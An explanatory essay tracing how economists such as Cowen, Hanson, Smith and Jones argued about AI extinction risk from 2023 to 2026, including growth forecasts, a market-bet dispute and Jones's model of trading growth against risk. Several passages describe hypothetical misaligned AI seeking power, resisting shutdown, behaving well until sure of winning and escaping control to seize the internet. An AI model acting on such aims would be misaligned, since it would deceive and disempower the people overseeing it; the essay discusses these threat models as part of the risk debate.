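# How economists' views on AI catastrophe changed after the debates of 2023

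## What economists and their opponents argued in 2023

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, an old argument about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone moved from specialist forums into magazines and podcasts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, called for a six-month moratorium on AI progress, and ten thousand people signed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the danger for some twenty years, asked in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. Several well-known economists answered that the fear was overblown, or at least badly argued. Some, but not all, have since partly changed their minds.

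The dispute is about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Lost jobs, propaganda and surveillance came up in the same conversations, but they are separate worries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though writers define the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person in almost every field.

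### The argument for catastrophe

The basic case has three steps.

1. People build very capable AI. Systems that can plan and act are worth a great deal of money, so companies keep improving them, up to AGI and then past it.
2. Its aims are not ours. The term for this is misalignment: an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. The aims need not be hostile. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system with an odd goal still has a reason to seek control.
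3. People cannot correct it. A system that thinks faster than its overseers and can copy itself may be able to stop them from switching it off.

The probability of catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of three steps: that people build such AI, that it is misaligned if they do, and that nobody can correct it if it is misaligned. Modest disagreements about the steps therefore produce large disagreements about the conclusion. Someone who gives each step 90% arrives at about 73%, while someone who gives each 50% arrives at 12.5%.

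Not everyone who worries about AI catastrophe accepts that the case for it fails if any one of a chain of claims is wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long surveys of AI news, argued in 2023 that much more powerful things take over from much less powerful ones by default, and that one can get most of the details wrong and still reach the same conclusion. On that view, a good outcome depends on a number of things going right.

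### Where the economists disagreed

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, disputed the claim about capability in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from a huge body of text to produce more text. Smith argued that such a system only talks, and only when somebody prompts it. People who meet a fluent talker assume it has the rest of human intelligence too, much as an audience that sees a fake hand in a sleeve assumes there is an arm.

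Smith then considered the ways humanity could die out quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons and killer robots, and found no plausible way for a chatbot to cause any of them. Smith argued that nobody sensible would let a text generator decide whether to launch missiles, and that a terrorist who got a weapon recipe from a chatbot could have found it a bit more slowly with a search engine. And if words alone could persuade people to destroy the world, Smith reasoned, some zealot or despot would eventually persuade them without a chatbot.

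AGI was another matter. It "might kill us", Smith allowed, but it did not exist and perhaps never would. Readers objected that hardly anyone in AI safety feared the chatbots of 2023 as such; what frightened them was the speed of progress and whatever came next. Smith replied that LLMs were a different kind of thing from AGI and not an early stage of it. That reply carries most of the weight of his post, because it offers no estimate of the danger if language models did turn out to be a step on the way. (Smith later said that he had missed something even about the models themselves.)

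Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, expected AI to become very capable but disputed the rest of the argument for catastrophe. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the online magazine Quillette, he predicted that the future would probably look like ordinary lawful capitalism, with many organisations supplying many AIs. These organisations would compete for customers and lose money when a product misbehaved, so they would test and monitor their AIs. The values shown in an AI's behaviour would be "roughly chosen" by its makers and buyers.

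Hanson argued that AIs with selfish aims could be restrained in the same way as selfish people. Economists, he wrote, think that people refrain from plundering each other mainly because of legal punishment and social disapproval, not kindness, and anyone who joins a violent grab has to fear being the next target. He did expect AIs to take something for themselves where their owners could not follow what they were doing. This is the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interests when you cannot fully observe what they do, and it already exists between shareholders and managers. Hanson compared the worst failures to a military coup or to managers stealing from a firm's owners. Such events are bad but usually do not threaten the rest of the world. He did not promise that people would stay in charge. AIs might slowly come to own and run more, and he had little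 patience with critics who would reject that outcome even if the AIs had earned their place under the existing rules.

In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), a discussion of the essay on LessWrong, the forum where much of the case for catastrophe took shape, one reader identified "roughly chosen" as the critical crux. A crux is a question whose answer would bring the two sides' conclusions closer together if both learned it. This reader understood Yudkowsky to believe that current methods cannot choose an AI's values even roughly. Another reader answered that the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT behaved far better than the raw model underneath it, so OpenAI had evidently managed to choose something. This is fair, but it could not settle much in 2023, because a chatbot too weak to gain anything by misbehaving would probably look well behaved whether or not its developers had roughly chosen its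 values.

Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, declined to debate the steps. He published his post on 27 March 2023, and the Free Press reprinted it in May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023). He argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had any real idea of what would follow, and that nobody would do better with AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely and extinction is a "distant possibility", on a par with all the other futures one might imagine. He also suspected that long arguments are biased towards gloom, because destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to explain how a complicated world will hold together.

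*AI risks* (2023), a blog post of 30 March, already lists replies from Scott Alexander, Smith and Mowshowitz, and a response from Cowen to Alexander. Smith broadly agreed with Cowen. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, did not. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accused Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He argued that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile alien starship on its way to Earth, nobody would be comforted by knowing little about alien starships. A hundred great inventions have failed to kill humanity, but a smarter species has also arisen from an earlier human ancestor about a dozen times, and on Alexander's count the older one disappeared each time. We cannot tell from history alone which of these comparisons to use.

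Alexander's own rule for assigning probabilities is weaker than his criticism of Cowen. He wrote that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, and that any other number needs a specific case. But the result depends on the statement's wording. "AI will cause extinction" and "AI will leave humanity worse off" cannot both start at 50% unless every bad outcome is extinction. Alexander made nearly the same complaint against people who count up scenarios and call each one equally likely. His demand that Cowen say what "distant" means still holds, because a 1% chance and a 33% chance call for very different behaviour.

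Mowshowitz agreed with Cowen about nearly every earlier technology and about the AI of the day, but disagreed about AI that exceeds human intelligence. He argued that a printing press has no goals, so the history of tools is poor evidence about AI that might have them. He also said Cowen had mixed the forecast with a separate claim, that China will build the technology if America does not. In his view, that claim may be true but has no bearing on how dangerous the technology is.

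### Cowen's request for a model

In May, Cowen made a more specific complaint on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. He had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI was supposed to end the world, and had concluded that nobody had made one in twenty years of serious discussion. He said that people who worry about climate change or COVID can point to models, and that even those who dislike the models can inspect their assumptions and test their results against data. According to the episode description, which Cowen (2023) shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also thought the worriers were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that was far from certain.

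Some readers on LessWrong were puzzled, because models of AI progress did exist, including forecasts of when AI might transform the economy. Others pointed out that none of those models covered how AI would kill people. The closest thing to a model of that was a 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which divides the three-step argument into smaller steps and assigns a probability to each.

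A team of modellers turned Carlsmith's report into interactive software that summer. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the user enters six probabilities, including the chance that advanced planning systems are feasible, that there are strong incentives to build them, that safe versions are much harder to make than merely useful ones, and, finally, that any human response fails. The program multiplies them. One sample set of inputs gives a 0.37% chance of catastrophe. Estimates from AI safety researchers who had reviewed Carlsmith's report give a median of 9.15%, and the curve the team fitted to these estimates puts about a tenth of experts above 17%. On a single question, one expert may say 15% and another 80%. The team remarked that two meteorologists rarely disagree this much about the chance of rain.

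This meets half of Cowen's request, because anyone can see the assumptions and argue with them one at a time. But the inputs are opinions, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

A later reply, *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, starts from the economists' own textbook model of an exchange economy, with n consumers and m goods. Consumer i begins with a bundle of goods eᵢ, faces prices p, and picks the bundle xᵢ with the highest utility among those it can afford (p·xᵢ ≤ p·eᵢ). Prices settle where demand for each good equals supply. Consumer 1 is a superintelligent AI with one extra choice, k. It trades like the other consumers if k = 0, and if k = 1 it kills them and takes their goods before trade begins.

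The theorem is that an equilibrium with k = 1 always exists, and that no other equilibrium gives the AI more utility. The proof is that after killing everyone, the AI holds the entire stock of every good. Under trade it can hold at most that stock, and by assumption it never prefers less to more.

The author admits that adding the option to kill "feels almost like cheating", and says the post is meant to make sceptics name their real objection. They might object that AI will lack the means, that its makers will give it a utility function that rules out murder, or that language models do not maximise a utility function at all. A commenter added that the model's economy has no production, so people are worth nothing to the AI beyond their belongings, whereas a real AI might do better by keeping them at work. The model shows clearly which assumptions produce the disaster, but not whether those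 assumptions hold, which is what Cowen doubted.

Growth economists such as Charles Jones of Stanford University instead took the chance of extinction as given and asked how much of that risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

### Four questions inside one "position"

In EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (August 2023), Mowshowitz argued that the debate was shallow because people assumed that everyone must be for technological progress or against it. Cowen, Hanson and Smith look like one camp under that assumption, but less so if we ask them separately whether AGI is here or near, how fast the economy will change, how likely extinction is, and what governments should do.

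Economists and their opponents disagreed about whether AGI had arrived or was near, partly because they used the word differently. Alexander wrote that GPT-4 "sort of qualifies as an AGI", because it was the kind of AI that most people had placed decades away. For Smith, AGI meant a machine that could do everything humans can do, only better, and he was not sure that LLMs had brought one any closer. Hanson thought the AIs of 2023 were still quite weak and a long way from having a big economic effect. Cowen called AI a truly transformational advance but did not define AGI. The Free Press version of his post describes AGI as AI that is "indistinguishable from human intelligence", a phrase that is not in the blog text as Mowshowitz quoted it.

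Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. In the extreme version, called "foom", one system finds a way to improve itself much faster than anything before it and leaves everyone else behind. Hanson put the chance of a disaster from foom at much less than one percent. But he thought an economy run by AIs might grow so quickly that people now alive would see changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. Cowen expected upheaval after a long calm. Smith (2023) praised Cowen's post in a tweet but disagreed that there had been a calm, because he thought radical technological change had been under way for over a decade. Mowshowitz thought a sudden takeover was quite likely but said his worry did not depend on it.

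Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33%, while Cowen refused to give a number. Smith was confident that AI would not cause extinction, but only in the case of language models. Mowshowitz saw disaster as the natural default, though he said his estimate was not 99% "or anything".

None of these arguments directly determines what governments should do. Cowen wanted America to press ahead. He argued that the quiet decades were ending anyway, that no deal with China was available, and that a delay might only bring a "more Chinese" version of the same problem. He also supported research on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims we intend, and had paid for some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. Hanson opposed a moratorium but was willing to extend liability law, and perhaps to require insurance, where an AI failure could hurt outsiders more than its makers. Rather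 than slow AI down, Smith wanted controls on nuclear weapons and bioweapons that could withstand human craziness. Mowshowitz had no hope of stopping OpenAI's next model but thought it self-defeating to declare an agreement with China impossible.

A person can change their mind about one of these questions but not the others. Someone may decide that AGI has arrived and worry less because nothing terrible happened. Someone else may double their estimate of the risk of extinction and still oppose a pause because they expect a rival country to ignore it. "Cowen has come round on AI" could therefore mean several things, and Yudkowsky would welcome only some of them.

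An economist who thinks differently in 2026 may have changed their mind mostly because of three years of new AI products, rather than the arguments made over the same period. Some of the 2023 positions were more vulnerable to new products than others. Smith based his on what chatbots could do at the time, so a better chatbot could undermine it without any further argument from Alexander or Mowshowitz. Hanson's would be weaker if companies turned out to be bad at noticing misbehaviour in their own systems. Cowen's is harder to undermine, because someone who believes nobody can foresee a technology's effects can take each surprise as confirmation.

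## Tyler Cowen: AGI is here, and catastrophe is still unlikely

In 2023 Cowen called AI a transformational advance without saying what would count as AGI. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a language model that works through a problem in steps and can search the web and run other programs as it goes. That same day, Cowen announced that AGI had arrived.

Cowen wrote of o3, "I think it is AGI, seriously," in the Marginal Revolution post *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* He dismissed benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models, and suggested that AGI might be like pornography, in that "I know it when I see it". His test was to ask the model lots of questions and then consider how much smarter one had expected AGI to be.

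Although Cowen had changed his answer on whether AGI was here, he wrote in the same post that AGI, however one defines it, is "not much of a social event per se". He wrote that people would need a long time to learn to use it properly. He did not expect share prices to move much, because investors already knew that AI was progressing rapidly.

### The dispute over o3

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, replied the next day in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. He complained that Cowen had ignored every existing definition of AGI, including those of the people who coined the term. The classic definition is roughly that an AGI can do any cognitive task a human can. Cowen had also not explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not.

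Marcus then listed failures that users had found within hours. Colin Fraser, another sceptic, tested o3 on adding whole numbers, which ordinary software always does correctly, and found it right about 87% of the time. Transluce, a company that studies how models reason, published many examples of o3 making things up. Even Ethan Mollick, a business professor who is usually optimistic about AI, called it only a "jagged" AGI, meaning that it was excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder.

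Marcus is right that nobody else can check a test that consists of Cowen's impression. The arithmetic is weaker evidence than it looks, since people also make mistakes in long sums and o3 could run a program to do them. But failing at a few ordinary tasks that people can do is enough to disqualify o3 as AGI on the classic definition. On a looser definition, such as matching people across most intellectual tasks, whether o3 qualifies depends on which tasks one counts.

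Cowen and Marcus disagree about whether AGI exists, but both think the alarm about extinction is exaggerated, so their positions on the label are a poor guide to their views on extinction. In September 2026 a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told viewers not to worry about that scenario, although he thinks AI is already causing harm in other ways.

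Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, raised a different objection in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They allowed that it "isn't crazy" to call o3 AGI, but argued that nothing important follows from it. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. A nuclear explosion was unmistakable proof that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed the world at once. They argued that AGI has no such clear milestone, and no level of capability at which its effects suddenly begin. They also thought the o3 launch had shown why "I know it when I see it" fails as a test for AGI. People judge a model by the kind of work they have in mind, and the gap between a clever model and a useful product varies greatly with the kind of work.

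This is close to Cowen's own claim that AGI is not a social event, and he has since moved closer to it. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind on 8 July, Cowen (2026) said he was not convinced that AGI is a well-defined concept. He fully accepted that very powerful AI was here or coming, but saw "a continuum rather than a discrete point". That view is hard to reconcile with naming a date for AGI.

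### Why Cowen expects half a percentage point

Cowen thinks AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He explained this forecast two months before o3 came out, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025). He based it on bottlenecks, steps that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit the whole process.

1. Some parts of the economy change slowly, and their share of it grows. Economists call this the cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, while a factory needs far fewer workers for the same output, so factory goods become cheap and more of our spending goes to things like concerts, schools and hospitals. Cowen expects government and other inefficient sectors to adopt AI late or badly. He told one AI developer that sitting in on a meeting of a university's faculty senate would be convincing enough.
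2. Fast sectors have slow steps too. Suppose that AI finds promising drugs ten times as quickly. The number of new medicines then depends on how fast the US Food and Drug Administration can approve them, and a still better AI makes no difference until the agency speeds up. Scarce energy or workers who hate AI can have the same effect.
3. When people and AI work together, the people will soon be the weakest part of the team. Here Cowen draws on the O-ring model, which takes its name from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model the worst performer can determine how well the whole job goes.
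4. New technologies usually spread more slowly than even well-informed observers expect. Electricity arguably took up to forty years. Cowen thinks AI will be quicker than that, but not by enough to change the picture.
5. Growth has been strangely steady. Cowen says that North America has had few years in which growth was very far from 2%, despite enormous changes in technology since 1600. He admits that he cannot explain this, and advises anyone else who cannot explain it against confident forecasts far from 2%.

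In an invented example of the third step, a job has ten stages that must all go right. AI handles nine of them with 99% reliability each, and a person handles the last with 70% reliability. The job succeeds about 64% of the time, and a perfect AI would raise that only to 70%. Cowen made the same point to *The Economist* in July 2025, saying that the stronger the AI, the more "the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025).

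Cowen has therefore not raised his forecast as models have improved. In a speech in New York in May 2026, he estimated that 40% to 50% of the US economy would be "very slow to adjust". He still expected growth to rise from 2% to 2.5%, whereas some people in Silicon Valley talk of 20% or 40% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). In the DeepMind talk, he said that some people he knows at Anthropic expect society to rebuild its institutions around AI within a year or two, which he called "very, very, very wrong".

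Under these forecasts, the economy would double in less than four years at 20% annual growth, or in 28 years at 2.5%. Cowen says that with compounding, an extra half point of growth makes the world very different after a few decades. That overstates the effect on measured output, which after thirty years would be about 16% larger than at 2% growth. He also cares about the half point because he thinks it could keep the US national debt manageable.

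The slow sectors alone cannot explain such a low number. If 45% of the economy, the middle of Cowen's range, kept growing at its usual 2% with no boost from AI, and the other 55% grew by 10% a year, the whole economy would grow by 6.4% in the first year. The cost disease would lower that figure later, as the slow part took up more of people's spending. But for the economy to grow by 2.5% from the start, the fast part must grow by only 2.9%. Most of the forecast therefore depends on bottlenecks inside the industries that do adopt AI. Cowen offers examples and historical comparisons for these bottlenecks but no measurements, and he calls the half point "very much a guess".

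The steadiness of past growth is also only partly reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor, who largely share Cowen's view about slow adoption, note that growth has accelerated sharply very few times, including during the Industrial Revolution. That record makes another acceleration unlikely, but a forecaster in 1700 relying on the same kind of record would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

### What slow adoption does to the risk of extinction

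Even if Cowen is right about all of this, extinction is not necessarily less likely. The argument for catastrophe requires that people build very capable AI, that this AI is misaligned, and that nobody can correct it, none of which is a claim about economic growth.

Cowen more or less accepts the first step. He says that none of his views on growth come from pessimism about what the models can do, and that he is as optimistic about the technology as the people who work on it. The second step concerns the aims a model acquires in training, which a slow drug regulator does not influence.

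Slow adoption does help with the third step. Narayanan and Kapoor give the best version of this argument in AI Snake Oil, although they make it about AI in general and not in defence of Cowen. They distinguish a system's capability, or how well it solves the tasks it gets, from its power, or how much it can change in the world. Power depends on what people connect the system to and what they allow it to do unsupervised. If banks, ministries and armies hand over control slowly, a misaligned system has less power, and people have longer to discover its faults while the damage is small. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that companies will have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight.

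But growth depends on the whole economy, and a catastrophe might need only a small part of it. The fastest adopters of AI include the companies that make it, which already use it to automate a good deal of their own research. A misaligned system could cause trouble from there while slower institutions, such as universities, were still adapting to AI. An AI agent that can break into computers could also spread without anyone deciding to adopt it, as computer worms do.

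In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned of something like this. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, he thought that large numbers of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within half a year. Whether or not that is realistic, none of Cowen's five steps gives a reason to doubt it. His O-ring argument is that extra intelligence is largely wasted when AI has to work with people, but he accepts that a more advanced model will do better at complex computing tasks that don't involve people, and escaping human control would presumably be one of them.

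Bottlenecks could still matter if they slowed AI research itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they do, because progress also requires computing power, money, and data that developers can only collect in the real world. They acknowledge that they could be wrong and that AI might learn to improve itself without limit, which could cause some sudden effects even if most of the economy adopted AI slowly. They want early warning systems for that reason. Cowen's list of bottlenecks covers the whole economy, and he does not argue that AI research will face the same ones.

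If AI is adopted slowly, growth will be lower, and people will be less likely to gradually hand over so much control that they cannot take it back. Slow adoption does much less to prevent a system from seizing control by itself, which is the case that most worries people like Yudkowsky.

### From a formal model to put options

Cowen has mostly left it to his opponents to prove that case. In 2023 he wanted them to produce a formal model, and more recently he has wanted them to bet. He was already asking for bets before 2026. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints a November 2024 essay about his claim that worried people should short the market, or bet that share prices will fall. He took their failure to do so as a sign that they did not quite believe what they said.

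Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, objected that this demand seemed to miss the point almost deliberately. His median forecast was that AI would boost the economy enormously, in which case a bet against shares would lose a lot of money. He also saw a smaller but real chance that AI would kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless.

In August 2026, Cowen quoted this in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* and replied that Chivers could keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, the strike price, until a set date. A put is cheap when its strike price is far below today's price, because it pays off only after a very large fall.

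In an example with invented prices, a share index stands at 100 and a one-year put with a strike price of 60 costs 50 cents. An investor buys 10,000 puts for $5,000. If the index falls to 40, each put is worth $20, because the investor can sell for $60 what now costs $40, and the puts are worth $200,000 in total. If the index stays above 60 all year, the investor loses the $5,000. The investor also loses it if the index climbs to 150 and then everyone dies.

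Cowen's answer to that last possibility is that many of the bad scenarios, and perhaps "almost all" of them, include periods of great worry and catastrophe well before the end. Prices would collapse, and worried people who had bet on a fall could collect their profits while money was still useful. If they were wrong about AI, they could think of their losses as the price of insurance they had not needed.

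This is a good answer to Chivers's claim that the bet is pointless, but it does not show that someone sincerely worried about AI would buy the puts. In the example the puts pay forty times their cost, so they break even if the chance of such a crash is 2.5% a year. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance over the next ten years puts the risk at about 1% a year. If in half of those cases the market crashes before the catastrophe and before the put expires, AI adds half a percentage point to the chance of a payout. The puts are then a fair bet only if the chance of an equally deep crash from all other causes is at least 2% a year. If it is 1%, the investor expects to get back $3,000 for every $5,000 spent. People do buy insurance on such terms, because money is worth more to them after a disaster, but a person could decline it without being a hypocrite.

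Someone who gives catastrophe a 50% chance over the same ten years would find these puts a bargain, again provided that half of the risk comes with a crash first. Much depends on that assumption, which Cowen does not argue for. An AI trying to take over would have good reason to behave well until it was sure of winning, and companies might be extremely profitable until then. If Cowen is right that nearly every path to disaster includes an earlier, smaller disaster, this matters far more for safety than for investors, because governments would also get a warning and could act on it. He uses the point only to recommend a trade, though it might be the best reason he has given for thinking extinction unlikely.

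Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, took up the challenge on 10 September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias 2026). He wrote that people worried about AI had mostly given him optimistic investment advice. They had told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well. Some recommend buying large amounts of call options, which pay if share prices rise far above today's level. As Yglesias describes it, they think AI will become transformative and that this has a real chance of ending in extinction. They want regulation because of the extinction risk, but they invest on the expectation that AI will be transformative. For an ordinary investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

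Yglesias expected Cowen to be dissatisfied with this, and Cowen's August post replies to part of it. Cowen wrote that long positions, bets on rising prices, are too easy. You can be completely wrong about AI and still earn the normal return on your shares, he argued, so only a bet on falling prices reveals what you really think. This objection applies to someone who owns an index fund, but not to someone who buys the call options, which expire worthless if shares rise by only a normal amount. Those buyers are betting that AI will be transformative, though not that it will kill people. Yglesias conceded that it was "a little embarrassing" that the worriers' position is so hard to tell apart from plain optimism about AI.

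When Cowen moved from models to puts, he also changed what he was asking for. A model lets other people inspect the reasons for a belief, while buying a put shows at most that the buyer holds it. If Chivers had bought $10,000 worth, nobody would have learned anything about whether AI is dangerous. Put prices might be evidence if a great many people traded on their views about AI, but only about disasters that leave somebody alive to collect. Cowen remarked in 2025 that market prices did not point to a very rapid transformation. For the same reason, those prices are decent evidence about growth but very poor evidence about sudden extinction.

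He also does not hold himself to the standard he applied to others in 2023. Economists have built formal models of bottlenecks, but his estimate of half a percentage point does not come from one. He wrote that the standard growth models "will not give us reliable answers" about AI, and he may well be right. But people who fear AI could say the same about their own forecasts, and he did not accept that argument from them.

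### Slowing AI down

Cowen's opposition to a slowdown has hardly changed since the first calls for a pause. Cowen (2023), in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, argued that a pause would politicise the technology, weaken American security and drive talented people away from the best companies. He also asked what proof would be enough to end it, and feared that politicians would extend it indefinitely. In March 2026 he published a column called "How to Lose the AI Arms Race". According to its summary line on The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page, the government may be tempted to put brakes on AI, but America's enemies will not. In another Free Press column that August, Cowen recalled answering "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop AI or slow it significantly. He thought the work would continue even if some of the big AI companies went bankrupt, much as Amazon and Google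 kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst.

The following month, some of the people he was talking about called for a slowdown themselves. Amodei did so in his essay, and Day (2026), in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, reported that others had too. Cowen does not seem to have responded publicly. His objection that talented people would go elsewhere is weaker than it was in 2023, because they would have fewer places to go if the leading companies slowed down together. His question about what would end a pause and his point about China still need answers.

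His growth forecast suggests that delay would cost little. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, starting one year later leaves the economy about half a percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. Cowen could reply that this leaves out much of what he hopes for, including longer lives and better medicine, and that a rival country would not wait. The argument about rivals is probably the more important part of his case, and it is separate from the question of whether AI might kill everyone.

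Cowen's tone on catastrophe has shifted a little, though not his conclusion. In 2023 he recommended "radical agnosticism" and treated extinction as one distant possibility among many. In July 2026 he signed a joint statement by economists about AI. Speaking at DeepMind that month, he again said that people should be broadly agnostic about so large a change, but added, "If you're agnostic, you ought to be worried." But he was talking about what happens to politics when lawyers, consultants and other successful professionals lose their position. A month later he suggested that people who fear extinction know "deep down" that AI will not turn out so badly.

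Cowen does not appear to have ever put a number on the risk. Alexander asked in 2023 what he meant by "distant", and three years later it could still mean one in a hundred or one in a million. That difference matters a great deal to someone weighing half a percentage point of extra growth against the chance of extinction.

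## Charles Jones: how much extinction risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, the Stanford growth economist, worked out one way to weigh growth against extinction risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asked how long a society should keep using an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. His answers range from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to never switching the AI on, and small changes in the assumptions can shift the answer from one extreme to the other.

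The working paper came out in November 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it a year later as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones had already presented both of its models on 26 May 2023, in a lecture for Markus' Academy (2023), a series of online economics talks at Princeton, so the paper probably didn't begin as a reply to that year's public argument. Cowen complained that same month that nobody had a model, though Jones's would not have satisfied him, because Jones assumes the chance of extinction. Jones had also been thinking about a related problem for years. In 2016 he argued that as people get richer, it may make sense to slow growth or redirect research towards saving lives. According to a 2024 article by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the AI work began as a rough calculation he did out of curiosity, and the result surprised him.

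### A rule for when to stop

Suppose people use a very advanced AI for T years. During that time, consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). Using the AI also carries a hazard rate δ, the chance per year of a catastrophe if one has not happened yet. The chance of surviving all T years is e^(−δT). At a hazard rate of 1%, for example, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving ten years.

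Jones then simplifies the model drastically by assuming that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once and that, if people survive, they consume c for ever. T therefore measures how intensively people use AI, though it is easier to picture as a number of years.

Let u(c) be the utility of a year of life at consumption c, and let being dead have a utility of zero. Expected welfare is then proportional to

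e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g. That is worth g · c · u′(c), where u′(c) is the marginal utility of consumption, or the value of a little more of it. The extra year also brings a chance δ of losing everything, which costs δ · u(c). People should carry on until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when

u(c) / (u′(c) · c) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The right side is the growth AI offers per unit of extinction risk. Population and the discount rate (how much less we count future welfare) cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

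American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, and Jones puts average annual consumption at about $40,000. A year of life is therefore worth roughly six years of consumption, so AI must add at least six percentage points of growth for every percentage point of annual extinction risk to justify the risk. Cowen expects half a point of extra growth. By Jones's rule, counting only consumption, that would justify an annual extinction risk of at most 0.083%, or about one in 1,200.

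In his example, Jones sets the growth rate, g, at 10%, five times the historical American rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He tries 1% and 2% for the hazard rate, δ, and says both are "completely made up". With g at 10% and δ at 1%, g/δ is 10, so people should use AI until the value of a year of life has risen from six years of consumption to ten.

How long that takes depends on the utility function. Jones uses a standard one:

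u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1.

γ (gamma) measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. The constant ū makes life better than death, and Jones chooses it so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at today's level. Setting today's consumption to 1 simplifies the calculation.

If γ = 1, the value of a year of life is ū + log c, and ū must be 6. For this value to rise from 6 to 10, log c has to rise by 4, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% growth a year, the 55-fold increase takes 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, so people accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

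If γ = 2, the value of a year of life is ūc − 1, and ū must be 7. That value reaches 10 when 7c = 11, so consumption rises by only 57%. This takes about 4.5 years and carries a 4.4% chance of extinction. If γ = 3, people stop after 2.4 years, with a 27% gain in consumption and a risk of just over 2%. These results match Jones's paper, which gives risks of 33%, 4% and 2% for γ = 1, 2 and 3.

Doubling the hazard rate to 2% lowers g/δ to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, at six years of consumption, so people should not use the AI at all, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. The hazard rate is an invented number, and with log utility, doubling it cuts the optimal use of AI from forty years to none.

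### Why gamma matters so much

With γ = 2, utility has a ceiling. Someone with today's average consumption has a utility of 6, and someone with unlimited wealth has a utility of 7. Even unlimited wealth would therefore make a year of life only a sixth better, which would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of dying immediately. Log utility has no ceiling because every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so a large enough fortune can compensate for almost any risk.

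If AI turns out safer than Jones supposed, the total risk of extinction can, oddly, rise. With log utility and a hazard rate of only 0.5%, the formula gives 140 years of use, and the total chance of extinction rises to 50%. Because each year of use is less risky, people choose so many more years of growth that they end up in greater danger. With γ = 2 the total risk rises only to about 5%, and it falls below 3% if the hazard rate drops to 0.1%.

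The risk a person would accept also depends on how much they consume. With γ = 2 and a hazard rate of 1%, someone who consumes twice the American average would refuse to use AI at all, because a year of that life is worth 13 years of consumption. Someone who consumes half the average would use AI for more than eleven years and accept an 11% chance of extinction. Jones notes that people in the poorest countries could reasonably be more willing to take the gamble than rich Americans. In slides from August 2025, he also wonders whether AI entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse.

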